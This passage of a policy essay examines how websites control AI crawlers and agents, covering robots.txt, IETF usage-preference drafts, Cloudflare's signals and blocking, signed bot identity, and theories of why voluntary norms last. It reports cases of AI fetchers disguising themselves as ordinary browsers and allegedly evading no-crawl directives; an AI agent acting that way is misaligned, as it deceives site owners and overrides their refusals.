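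The exemption is therefore easiest to defend when a user names a page and only that user sees the result, and hardest when the program chooses the pages itself and keeps them to answer other people's questions. None of the companies' policies distinguishes between these cases.

Anthropic's policy gives hosts more control but puts Anthropic at a disadvantage. If a newspaper disallows both Claude-User and ChatGPT-User, Claude can't read its articles for a user, but ChatGPT still can. Bidder's Edge faced the same cooperation problem with its rivals. Anthropic's promise covers only three named bots. Anthropic deals separately with the browsers it hosts for Claude to complete tasks in, which use the name Claude-Agent.

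### The Internet Archive's exemption

The Internet Archive decided before OpenAI and Google did that its purpose exempted it from robots.txt. When it announced in 2017 that it would move away from robots.txt, it had already stopped consulting the file on American government and military sites. It argued that site owners write these files with search engines in mind, and that a historical record should not lose pages because of them. It continued to accept removal requests by email.

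The Archive, like the operators of user-triggered fetchers, decided for itself that robots.txt was meant for other bots. But the Archive is a nonprofit that shows readers the original page with its address and date, so it doesn't replace the publisher's work with its own summary. It also gave owners another way to refuse. A host that wants to refuse ChatGPT-User can no longer rely on robots.txt and may have to block the bot, which OpenAI makes easier by publishing its IP addresses.

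Archives may now be losing access to websites because of AI companies. Longpre and colleagues warned that publishers' restrictions on commercial AI crawlers also shut out archives and researchers. A host can exempt the crawlers it trusts, but a blanket ban is quicker to write.

### What the studies can't see

Most of this evidence concerns bots that give their real names. Kim and colleagues matched 317,532 of the 761,956 visits in their logs to known bots. The rest came from both people and programs, which the researchers could not reliably tell apart.

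xAI's fetcher shows how much such a study can miss. It used the user-agent strings of ordinary Mac browsers and sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 network addresses, spread over about 1,260 networks. Chen and colleagues identified it only because they had put their own tag in each web address. An ordinary host would see what looked like thousands of separate readers. Even Eichmann's relatively permissive rules of 1994 expected a bot that worked for one person to tell the host who was responsible for it.

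A company can also run named and unnamed bots at the same time. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots. Perplexity disputed the accusation, and Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots. If Cloudflare was right, a study that looked only for PerplexityBot would have overstated Perplexity's compliance.

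Bots that use false names can also make an honest operator look bad. Kim and colleagues found that 33 of 9,103 visits under the name "Googlebot" came from networks Google doesn't normally use. For visits under the name of Baidu's crawler, it was 381 of 15,132. These numbers are too small to explain most of the disobedience, though the university's security tools had probably removed other impostors before the researchers saw the logs.

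Server logs also can't show what a company does with a page after fetching it. OpenAI says that if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may use one crawl for both training and search. If the site allows only OAI-SearchBot, the owner has to trust OpenAI to keep those pages out of its training data. Liu and colleagues point out that owners have no way to check such promises.

A ban also does little about pages that a company already has. Anthropic treats a restriction on ClaudeBot as a request to leave a site's "future materials" out of its training datasets. If a newspaper adds the rule today, its old articles may already be in a dataset.

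## Signed identity, shared opt-outs and network blocking

With robots.txt, a host has to learn the name of every new AI crawler, can't tell whether a visitor is using a false name, and can't stop a crawler that ignores the file. Engineers are working on a separate mechanism for each problem.

| Mechanism | What happens | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opt-out | The host states once how AI companies may use its pages | Each AI company |
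| Signed identity | The bot proves which domain it belongs to | The host |
| Network blocking | A company that carries the site's traffic turns the bot away | That company, unless the host changes the setting |

### What the AI Preferences group has agreed

In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to write a standard for websites to state how AI companies may use their pages. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, writes that work on the EU's code of practice partly prompted the group's creation. Signatories to the code promise to respect machine-readable opt-outs, so an agreed format is useful.

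The group is writing one document that defines kinds of use and another that explains how to attach a preference to a page. The August 2026 version of the definitions, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, has two categories:

- **AI model training** means using a page to adjust the parameters of a model that generates content.
- **Search** means using a page in a service whose main purpose is to pick out pages and send people to them. The service has to link to the original, and any excerpt has to help people judge whether the page is relevant. Writing a summary of the page doesn't count as search.

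A newspaper that wants search but not training would write `train-ai=n, search=y`. If it leaves a category out, its preference is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a company should then do. If two statements conflict, the stricter one applies. Allowing search also allows a company to train models on the page if they are used only for search, so the newspaper's articles could still help train a ranking system.

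Even these two definitions took a long time. An earlier version, reproduced by Open Future (2026), put AI training in a much broader category covering automated analysis of text and data in general. The group tried to finalise its drafts but could not reach consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the group's website. Minutes published by the IETF (2026) record that by March the chairs had removed many of the contentious terms. The chairs also complained that the group made progress at its meetings but little between them. The group had already moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 (IETF, *AI Preferences (aipref)*), and it was still revising the definitions in September 2026.

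The group disagrees most about what it variously calls AI use, inference or grounding, which means an AI product reading a page to answer a question without training on it. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) show the group debating this in April, and Cooper reports that it had not reached agreement by November. On the IETF's mailing list, participants discussed in August what counts as "directly provided by the user", and someone asked in October why the group was protecting "non-consensual" uses of this kind. This is much the same argument as whether user-triggered fetchers have to follow robots.txt. The disagreement matters most for agents, which mainly read pages to carry out a task and seldom train on them.

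### Why a host can't check a usage preference

If a crawler breaks a `Disallow` line, the forbidden request appears in the host's log. A usage preference is harder to check because it applies after the crawler has fetched the page. Suppose the newspaper allows search but refuses training, and a company's crawler fetches 10,000 articles. All 10,000 requests are acceptable, and the newspaper's log looks the same whether the company uses the articles only for search or also trains a model on them, because the training happens on the company's own computers.

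A model sometimes reproduces an article word for word, but developers try to prevent this, so a model that doesn't reproduce an article may still have been trained on it. Even a perfect copy might have come from another website that republished the article. A court or regulator can demand a company's training records, but an ordinary host can't.

Keller and Thomson's draft lets companies choose whether to follow a preference and does not define when they should, a weakness it shares with Do Not Track.

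### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare introduced its own version while the group was still negotiating. In September 2025 Cloudflare (2025) defined three signals: `search`, `ai-train`, and `ai-input`, which covers the disputed case of an AI product that reads a page to answer a question. A host adds a line to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

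Cloudflare said it would add these two signals to the robots.txt files of more than 3.8 million domains whose owners had already asked it to manage the file and refuse AI training. It left out `ai-input` because it did not know what those customers wanted. It also wrote an accompanying notice that makes following the signals a condition of access and reserves the owner's rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. A month later, Romm (2025) proposed Cloudflare's categories to the IETF group in *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals*.

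The 3.8 million domains show how quickly an intermediary can spread signals among hosts. They aren't evidence that AI companies honour those signals, and Cloudflare acknowledged that "some companies might simply ignore them". Publishers had the same difficulty with ACAP, which search engines declined to support. There is also a technical obstacle, because `Content-Signal` is a new kind of line in robots.txt and Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise (Sasson, 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*).

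### The October 2026 training opt-out

Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, avoided that obstacle by reusing the lines that crawlers already read. On 30 October 2026 he submitted a draft to the IETF, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, in which the host writes an ordinary robots.txt group but names a purpose where the crawler's name would normally go. A newspaper could publish this file:

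```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first group lets every crawler fetch every page. In the other, the site owner asks companies not to train AI on anything except the press kit. As in any robots.txt file, the longest matching rule applies, so training is allowed on `/press-kit/logo.html` but not on `/news/today.html`.

A crawler that isn't named in the file falls back on the `*` group, but Sasson explains that the training preference never does. Without this exception, the newspaper's `Allow: /` could look like consent to training, even if the editor had written it years before AI training was a concern. An old file with a `*` group therefore contains no training preference, whatever rules are in that group.

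Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would honour the signal, and Kelley told the working group that Anthropic had started building support for it. None of them had switched on support at the time. The table is based on *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) and on Sasson's account.

| Company | Start date | What changes |
|---|---|---|
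| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Its older opt-outs, NoArchive and NoCache, stop working for AI on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 | The signal has the same effect as blocking Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Its existing crawler controls stay in place |
| Anthropic | None given | No details announced |

The signal's effect will vary somewhat by company. At Google, it will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* that Microsoft is offering separate choices for training and grounding. A recipe site can therefore tell Microsoft that chatbots may cite it but not learn from it, while using the shared signal at Google opts it out of both. Neither company will lower a site's ranking in ordinary search results for using the signal.

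OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the plan a "voluntary effort" and encourages other companies to join. Hosts benefit because they no longer have to keep track of each company's crawlers. The four companies probably give up little. In published tests, GPTBot and ClaudeBot already stayed out of sites that banned them, so honouring the signal mostly means accepting a refusal that is easier to write. The companies could lose more if popular website software starts adding the line by default, because far more sites would then refuse training. They might object, as advertisers did with Do Not Track, that the site owners had never made a choice.

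### Cooper's criticisms

Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute and once chaired the IETF, thinks the announcements left out important context. Kelley's draft is one of more than 1,000 submitted each year and has no official standing. The working group had already adopted a different draft with a similar mechanism for robots.txt. But if four of the largest companies support Kelley's version and site owners update their files to use it, it may become the standard in practice whatever the group decides. She adds that OpenAI has contributed little to the group, although the company referred to its "continued participation" in its announcement.

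Cooper also asks why the draft covers only training. The group had mostly agreed on a definition of search, and Google and Microsoft control almost the whole web search market. The draft could have let hosts declare "search: yes; AI training: no" in the same format. Publishers have also shifted their attention from training to AI products that read their pages to answer questions, which the draft doesn't address.

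A fair reply to the first criticism is that operators followed robots.txt and DMARC for years before the IETF standardized either. The working group has also missed its deadline, which puts it in a weak position to ask companies to wait. Kelley's approach works with the file format that crawlers already use, an advantage that Cooper acknowledges.

The second criticism is harder to answer. *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google began introducing a separate control for AI search in June 2026, before site owners could get the click data they would need to decide whether to use it. Britain's competition authority had earlier consulted on possible requirements for such controls, according to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. But Google's control applies only to Google, so site owners still have to learn each company's system.

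### How a bot signs its requests

None of these signals helps a host identify its visitors. Web Bot Auth lets a bot prove its identity with a cryptographic signature, much like the DKIM signatures used for email. Another IETF group is developing it from a proposal by Cloudflare engineers. Suppose a company runs an agent called ShopBot from the domain shopbot.example, and the agent requests a page from store.example.

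1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on shopbot.example.
2. ShopBot prepares its request and lists the parts it will sign. These include the name of the site it is visiting, the time, and an expiry time.
3. It signs those parts with the private key and adds the signature to the request, along with the address of its own domain.
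4. The store fetches the public key from shopbot.example, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. If the signature is valid, the store decides whether to let ShopBot in, limit its speed, charge it or refuse it.

Leaving out the long strings of characters, the added lines look like this:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://shopbot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
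  created=1796428800;expires=1796428860;
  keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

`@authority` stands for the name of the site, here store.example. If someone copies the signature and uses it at another shop, the check fails because the site's name is different. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they make this signature valid for one minute.

A valid signature proves that the sender had access to shopbot.example's private key. A user-agent string doesn't prove who sent the request, and a list of network addresses is reliable only while it is up to date. An operator can also move a signed bot to another data centre without asking every host to update its records.

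The signature doesn't prove that ShopBot is well behaved. A scraper can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly, just as a spammer can pass DMARC with their own domain. The signature also doesn't show which person ShopBot is working for or what the company will do with the page. A company can also sign one bot's requests and send others unsigned, so a host can't conclude from honest signed visits that the company made no others.

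Signing is easiest when the agent runs on its developer's servers, where the private key can stay secret. Perplexity's Comet assistant instead sends its requests from the user's browser. If the developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser, somebody would soon extract it and impersonate the agent. The developer could give each copy its own key or have its servers sign each request, but both take more work and create a record of what people do.

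### Identifiers for individual agents

Web Bot Auth identifies a domain, which may represent millions of users. If one person tells ShopBot to flood a store with fake orders, the store can only block all ShopBot users or none of them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chatbot conversation, its own identifier. A host could use the identifier to look up information about that instance, including past incidents, and could block only that instance.

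*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) took the idea further, discussing ways to bind an agent to a person or company who answers for it and to certify facts about its behaviour. Wikipedia's editors could have used such a system with TomWikiAssist, which gave a name for its operator that nobody on the talk page could verify. But they would also have needed the operator to take part, and an operator like MJ Rathbun's, who used separate accounts and has stayed anonymous, would have had good reason to refuse.

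Identifiers would therefore spread mainly if hosts rewarded agents that used them or turned away agents that didn't. So far, few developers seem to feel that pressure. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents. Most did not disclose by default that they were AI, and some were built to look like a person browsing. ChatGPT Agent was the only one the researchers found signing its requests. Developers may do more than they document, and some have probably started signing since then.

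Identifying itself may put an agent at a disadvantage. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) tested 555 websites belonging to merchants that two payment companies name as clients. The tests used a simple bot and an automated browser, both of which openly gave their names. Neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for shops and 43% for the 35 travel sites.

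The researchers didn't send a disguised bot to the same sites, so it is unclear how many of the refusals were a response to the declared names. Their bots also came from an unfamiliar company, and a store might treat ChatGPT Agent differently. Still, a developer whose AI travel agent declared its name and was refused by two in five sites would see little advantage in declaring it.

### Blocking by the network

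Cloudflare can enforce a refusal without the bot's cooperation. A site that uses its service points its domain name at Cloudflare's servers, so every request reaches Cloudflare first. If a request comes from a bot that the site refuses, Cloudflare can return an error instead of passing the request on. It recognises honest bots by their names, network addresses or signatures, and tries to detect disguised ones by their behaviour. When it announced Content Signals in 2025, Cloudflare recommended combining the signals with this kind of blocking.

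For years, Cloudflare blocked AI crawlers only if a customer chose to block them. On 1 July 2025 it reversed this for new domains. It began asking owners whether they wanted to admit AI crawlers, and blocked the crawlers unless the owner said yes. It also started testing a system that let sites charge crawlers for each page. Roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, so its default affects a large part of the web even though the change applied only to new domains.

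In September 2026 Cloudflare extended its default blocking to agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues, who don't name the company, describe a large network that now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with adverts on domains new to the network. Blocking agents from these pages makes commercial sense, because an agent can read a page without any person seeing the adverts that pay for it. But the rule also blocks agents that would have bought something, and it treats an agent sent by one reader much like a crawler collecting pages for a company.

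### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that blocking gives a few intermediaries too much power. Cloudflare decides which programs count as agents and what happens on sites whose owners never look at the setting. It also sells tools for managing bots, so it benefits if hosts worry about them. Its defenders can reply that owners are free to change the setting, and that AI companies used to make these decisions for them. Signatures also make hosts less dependent on Cloudflare, because any server can check one against a public key. But a small host that has verified the name shopbot.example still needs to know whether to trust ShopBot. It will probably rely on a large company's list, as small mail servers rely on other people's blocklists.

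A default block also hurts little-known operators most. A new search engine, a university researcher and a web archive are all treated as unwanted crawlers until someone makes an exception for them, while Google can count on most sites to make one. Cloudflare itself warned in 2025 that newer AI companies would be at an unfair disadvantage if owners moved their pages behind logins, and it presented Content Signals as a way to avoid that. A default block puts newcomers at a similar disadvantage.

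Signing gives new crawlers some help. It requires little more than creating a key and publishing a file, and it stops impostors from damaging an honest crawler's reputation. Hosts could also admit whole categories, such as archives, if someone they trusted kept the list. But a signature only identifies a newcomer, which still has to build a reputation on sites that may not let it in.

Other critics worry about anonymity. If hosts turn away every unsigned agent, people may have to use one from a large company that records what they do. A blind person who relies on an agent to read web pages would have more to lose than most. A Web Bot Auth signature doesn't name the user, which partly addresses this concern. Identifiers for individual agents carry a greater risk, since websites could share records and track the same agent across their sites. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues,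 2024) had itself discussed the dangers of weakening privacy and concentrating power.

Cryptography can reduce that risk. In 2024, Steven Adler and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let users show a website that they are real people without revealing who they are. Each website would see a different pseudonym, so the sites could not match their records. However, whoever issued the credentials could decide who received one.

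Competition law is the least settled issue. Hosts benefit from having one common signal for refusing training, but four competitors announced on the same day how they will treat other people's work. Two of them dominate web search, which the signal doesn't cover. Companies often agree on technical formats without breaking the law, and each of the four is implementing this one on its own schedule and with different coverage. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the arrangement.

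The AI Preferences group will not settle the competition question. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, Nottingham (2026) told the group's mailing list on 25 November that members were raising such concerns more often. He and his fellow chair ruled that the group is the wrong place to analyse the law, accuse companies of harming competition or argue about who controls the market. Members may still say briefly that they can't join a discussion for legal reasons, and they can take complaints to the IETF's lawyers. The chairs will moderate anyone who keeps arguing the point. This may help the engineers finish their definitions, but publishers who think the choice of definitions favours the largest companies will have to make that case elsewhere.

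## Conditions that separate lasting norms from failed ones

Auto-responders have mostly avoided loops since the 1980s without signatures or network blocking, which give hosts new ways to turn bots away. Do Not Track failed despite a detailed specification and the support of the large browser makers. Two of the best-known explanations of why people follow rules that no government enforces come from studies of whaling ships and irrigation canals.

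### Close-knit groups

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson hypothesized that close-knit groups tend to develop everyday rules that leave their members better off overall. A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each of them enough power and information to keep the others in line. *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms* (Ellickson, 1989) applied this idea to whalers. It is also the central idea of his later book *Order without Law* (1991), about neighbours who settle disputes without going to court.

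Whaling crews often had rival claims to the same whale. Off Greenland, where British crews hunted slow right whales, a whale belonged to a boat as long as a line connected them. Sperm whales fight harder and often break the line, so crews hunting them tended to award the whale to the boat whose harpoon stuck first, provided it kept up the chase. Both rules rewarded the crew that did the hardest part of the work. No government or trade association wrote these rules, but many American captains came from the same few ports, where a captain who cheated would face gossip.

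Ellickson found something similar among ranchers in Shasta County, California. Neighbours there shared water supplies, fences and a volunteer fire department, so a rancher whose cattle ate someone's grass could make up for it in another way. If the rancher didn't, the neighbours usually started with gossip or mild retaliation, and might then complain to the county, ask for compensation and, rarely, sue. Ranchers who let their cattle roam the mountains in summer followed these customs less carefully, perhaps because they dealt more briefly with the people their animals bothered.

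If this is right, a norm for bots should hold among operators who expect to keep dealing with each other and with the same hosts, and weaken as strangers arrive or members prepare to leave. American whalers seldom took ownership disputes to court until the 1850s, when their industry began to decline. Ellickson suggests that some of them saw the end coming and decided to cheat. He also points out that the whalers' rules encouraged rapid hunting, which worsened overhunting. A norm can last because it suits the people who follow it, even if it harms everyone else.

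*The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (Deal, 2011) argues that a court misunderstood the whalers and that scholars repeated the mistake. In Deal's account, crews in the Sea of Okhotsk had no universal rule and settled each dispute by common sense. If that is right, the whalers still show that close-knit groups can keep the peace, but they are weaker evidence that such groups do so by agreeing on good rules.

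### Monitoring and small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and canals, where whatever one person takes is no longer available to others. The capacity of a small web server in 1994 was much the same. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that long-lived systems had in common and, as she recalls in her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), felt like "a dope" for not finding any. What the systems shared was more general, and Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, set it out as eight design principles:

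1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. People's benefits are in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside authorities let users organise themselves.
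8. In large systems, small organisations sit within larger ones.

Records of fines from Castellón, in eastern Spain, give a rare measure of compliance. Ostrom estimates that in the fifteenth century about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three out of four, the rate would have been only about 3%.

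The fines were usually a few pennies, far less than stolen water could be worth in a drought. Ostrom thinks a small fine works mainly as information. The offender learns that someone noticed, and everyone else is reassured that they aren't the only ones obeying. A harsh penalty could turn a usually cooperative farmer against the system. Japanese villages also started with small penalties, and a guard might ask an occasional offender for sake, but the most serious cases could end in banishment.

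By this reasoning, a bot norm should last if hosts notice violations and respond mildly at first, and if operators have a say in the rules. Wikipedia comes closest to meeting these conditions, with its public discussions, bot trials and blocks. The open web fails the first principle because anyone can start a crawler.

Ostrom's principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox coded 33 studies that had tested them and found moderate or strong support in 24, according to Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong. Critics object that she left out conditions such as group size. She replies that those conditions help explain whether people organise at all, while her principles address why some arrangements last.

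### Code, markets and who pays

In *Code v2*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig (2006) describes four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which online means code. To reduce thefts of car radios, for example, a government could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could make each radio work in only one car. A community can punish someone for breaking a norm only afterwards, as Lessig (1999) points out in *The Law of the Horse*, whereas the locked radio removes the reason to steal it.

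Each constraint can support or undermine the others, so a norm should do best when the other three support it. Commercial interest supported robots.txt when search engines needed sites' goodwill, but it worked against Do Not Track. Lessig's framework is more useful for listing the pressures on an operator than for predicting which will prevail. Mayer-Schonberger (2008) also objects in *Demystifying Lessig* that the framework treats markets as a collection of separate choices and neglects the process behind them. In email, for example, a small sender can't realistically choose to do without Gmail's users.

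Thaler and Aboba (2008) studied a narrower question in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), which compares successful and failed protocols, the technical rules that programs use to communicate. They concluded that a protocol's success depends most on meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else joins. It also helps if the people who do the work are the ones who gain.

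Good design mattered little to initial adoption. WEP, an early system for securing Wi-Fi, was badly designed but spread widely because any network's owner could switch it on and get some protection when there was no alternative. Multicast, a more efficient way to send the same stream to many people, failed to spread across the internet because every router along the way had to support it, while the main benefit went to applications.

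On this view, checks against email loops should spread easily, since they protect the mailbox of whoever installs them. Do Not Track should struggle, because it benefits users but burdens advertisers. Thaler and Aboba warn that failed designs can have these advantages too, and they suggest waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure. ACAP, P3P and Do Not Track are old enough to judge by that standard, but Web Bot Auth and the IETF's work on AI preferences are still too new.

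### When does complying pay?

A crawler operator may gain by cheating a host once, but most operators want to crawl the host again. A repeated game shows when the fear of losing access is enough to stop an operator from cheating. The payoffs below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Operator's payoff in a round when it violates the rule | 5 |
| R | Its payoff in a round when everyone complies | 3 |
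| P | Its payoff in each round after hosts shut it out | 1 |
| d | Weight it puts on the next round compared with this one | 0.9 |
| q | Chance that hosts trace a violation to it | To be calculated |

With d at 0.9, the operator values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now, perhaps because it is impatient or doesn't expect to be around. If hosts trace a violation, they shut the operator out permanently.

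1. An operator that always complies gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−d), or 30.
2. An operator that violates once gets T immediately. In every later round it gets P if hosts traced the violation and R if they didn't. Its expected total is T + d[qP + (1−q)R]/(1−d).
3. Complying pays if the total in step 1 is at least as large as the total in step 2. Multiplying both by (1−d) gives R ≥ (1−d)T + dR − dq(R−P).
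4. Rearranging gives dq(R−P) ≥ (1−d)(T−R), and therefore:

q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / [d(R−P)]

With these numbers, q must be at least 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. An operator gains 2 once from a violation. If it is shut out, it loses 2 in every later round, which has a present value of 18, so a one-in-nine chance of being shut out cancels the gain.

Now suppose the reward for complying, R, falls to 1.5, perhaps because hosts have closed their most valuable pages. A violator gains 3.5 but, if shut out, loses only 0.5 a round, or 4.5 in present value. To deter violations, hosts would have to trace about 78% of them. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

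| Change to the original example | Chance of tracing needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11 |
| A violation pays 10 | 0.39 |
| Complying pays 1.5 | 0.78 |
| The operator may soon leave, so d is 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Complying pays 1.3 | More than 1, so no amount of tracing is enough |

In the last row, the operator has so little to lose that it would cheat even if hosts were certain to catch it. Better tracing can't make such a rule last unless somebody also raises the reward for complying or the penalty for cheating. An automatic-reply loop, by contrast, fills the owner's own mailbox, so T is lower than R and the owner does better to comply even if q is zero.

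### What the model leaves out

Shutting an operator out for good is difficult if it can return under a new name. If the exclusion lasts only one round, an operator that is certain to be caught loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 it gains by cheating. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a good deal of cooperation can survive easy name changes if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a reputation. Honest newcomers are treated poorly too, as owners of new mail servers are. *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) proves that sufficiently patient players can cooperate even when nobody can verify anyone's name, but it doesn't show that real operators would.

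The model also assumes that hosts never blame the wrong operator and are always willing to block one that breaks the rules. A newspaper that depends on Google for readers may tolerate a violation rather than block Google.

Fear of being the only one to adopt a rule can also prevent adoption. *Architectural innovation* (2012) describes the adoption of new network protocols as a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but anyone who cooperates alone does worst. Suppose the developer of an AI agent and an online store each get a payoff of 3 if the agent signs its requests and the store checks the signatures. Each gets 2 by doing nothing, and 0 by signing or checking alone. Neither has any reason to cheat, but each should act only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

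### The cases compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about the operators or companies that were asked to follow each rule. The software column covers their own software, not that of whoever made the request.

| Case | Cost of complying | Benefit to the complier | Are violations visible? | Attribution | Number of operators | Gatekeeper | Software complies by default | Legal backing | Outcome |
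|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt: search crawlers | Low | High | Yes | Good for large companies | Many | No | Often | Little | Lasted |
| Automatic replies | Low | High | Yes | Weak | Very many | No | Yes | No | Lasted |
| Wikipedia's bot approval | Medium | Medium | Mostly | Good | Few | The host | No | No | Lasted |
| Local rules on chat networks and forums | Low | Medium | Mostly | Weak | Many | Each host | Sometimes | No | Mixed |
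| Usenet's posting limit | High | None | Yes | Weak | Many | No | No | No | Replaced by enforcement |
| Bulk email rules | Medium | High | Yes | By domain | Many | Yes | Sometimes | Some | Enforced and widely met |
| ACAP | Medium | None | Yes | Good | Few | The search engines themselves | No | No | Never adopted |
| P3P | High if honest | Cookies accepted, honest or not | Partly | Good | Many | Internet Explorer | No | Unused | Adopted, then gamed |
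| Do Not Track | Low technically, high in lost data | None | No | Good | Many | No | No | Disclosure only | Abandoned |
| Global Privacy Control | Low technically, high in lost data | Avoids fines | Partly | Good | Many | No | No | Yes, in California | Mixed |
| Robots.txt: AI training crawlers | Medium | Little | Fetching only | Good for named bots | Many | Sometimes | No | Some, in the EU | Mixed |
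| Robots.txt: user-triggered fetchers | High | Little | If named | Varies | Many | Sometimes | No | Little | Mostly rejected |

### Testing the explanations

Being easy to implement is not enough to make a norm last. A website needs very little code to read `DNT: 1`, yet Yahoo and Twitter stopped honoring it. Bulk email senders did more work, setting up three kinds of authentication, because Google and Yahoo required it. Ease of compliance could still explain which norms last if losing advertising data counted as a difficulty, but "difficulty" would then mean little more than a reason to refuse.

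Cooperation can fail even when it depends on only a few parties. ACAP mainly needed three search engines to adopt it, and all three declined. Yet large numbers of mailbox owners follow the rules on automatic replies. *Norms in Law and Economics* points out that scholars use "norm" both for what people usually do and for what they must do to avoid punishment. Mailbox owners follow these rules only in the first sense, because a much smaller group of programmers chose for them.

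Visibility and attribution were not enough to save ACAP or P3P, because nobody with power over the companies acted on what they saw.

Search engines followed robots.txt for decades without guards, fines or a court, which Ostrom's principles don't easily explain. Large search engines had little to gain from disobeying, and this is a simpler explanation than the threat of being blocked. A defender of her principles could still argue that this threat counted as a penalty, since any host could block a crawler, even if hosts seldom did.

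Gatekeepers can make a rule work, as they did for bulk email, but their effect depends on what they check. Gmail verifies signatures and counts complaints, whereas Internet Explorer never checked whether a site's P3P policy was true. A gatekeeper can also help make a rule fail, as Google did with ACAP.

Defaults work best in the software that has to follow the rule, such as the `vacation` program that sends automatic email replies. Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default in its browser, but the browser only sends the request, and compliance was up to the websites that received it.

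Legal backing has a mixed record. P3P failed even with it, robots.txt lasted for decades with little of it, and many sites still appear to ignore Global Privacy Control despite fines.

The condition that best fits the record is whether a norm benefited those who complied with it. That benefit was at least moderate for all three norms that lasted, and absent for ACAP, Do Not Track and Usenet's posting limit. The main exceptions are recent. In published tests, GPTBot and ClaudeBot stayed out of sites that banned them, although their companies gained little from it. The companies may have been influenced by lawsuits, European rules and concern for their reputations, or the extra pages may not have been worth much to them. Anthropic's decision to apply robots.txt to its user-triggered fetcher is harder to explain, because its rivals' fetchers don't follow the file.

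In every case where a norm lasted or became widely followed, either operators benefited directly from complying, or someone checked their conduct and could deny them access to something they needed. None of the clear failures met either condition.

### How far to trust the comparison

The table has only 12 rows for eight possible causes. If each cause were simply present or absent, there would be 256 combinations, and the table could cover at most 12 of them. The rows also aren't independent. Three are about robots.txt, and three are about privacy signals that affected many of the same advertising companies.

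Any comparison of lasting and failed norms leaves out the ones that were forgotten. Suppose engineers in the 1990s proposed 100 simple rules that took little effort to follow, of which five lasted and 95 disappeared without leaving a record. Someone who studied only the five would conclude that such rules last, when 95% of them failed. The failures people remember are also unusual. ACAP and Do Not Track left records because large companies fought over them in public, which probably makes corporate self-interest look more important than it was for failed norms in general.

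Google and Yahoo introduced authentication requirements, complaint limits and the threat of rejection together, so we can't tell from the email record which mattered most. An experiment could separate such causes by changing one at a time, as the Usenet cancellers' moratorium roughly did.

Hindsight may also bias the ratings. Raters who know how a case ended may overstate the cost of a rule that failed, such as Do Not Track, or the benefits of one that lasted, such as robots.txt. Ideally, several people would rate each case without knowing its outcome, but it would be hard to find qualified people who didn't already know about robots.txt. Ellickson gave a similar warning about his own explanation of the whalers' rules, and wrote that successful predictions would be more persuasive.
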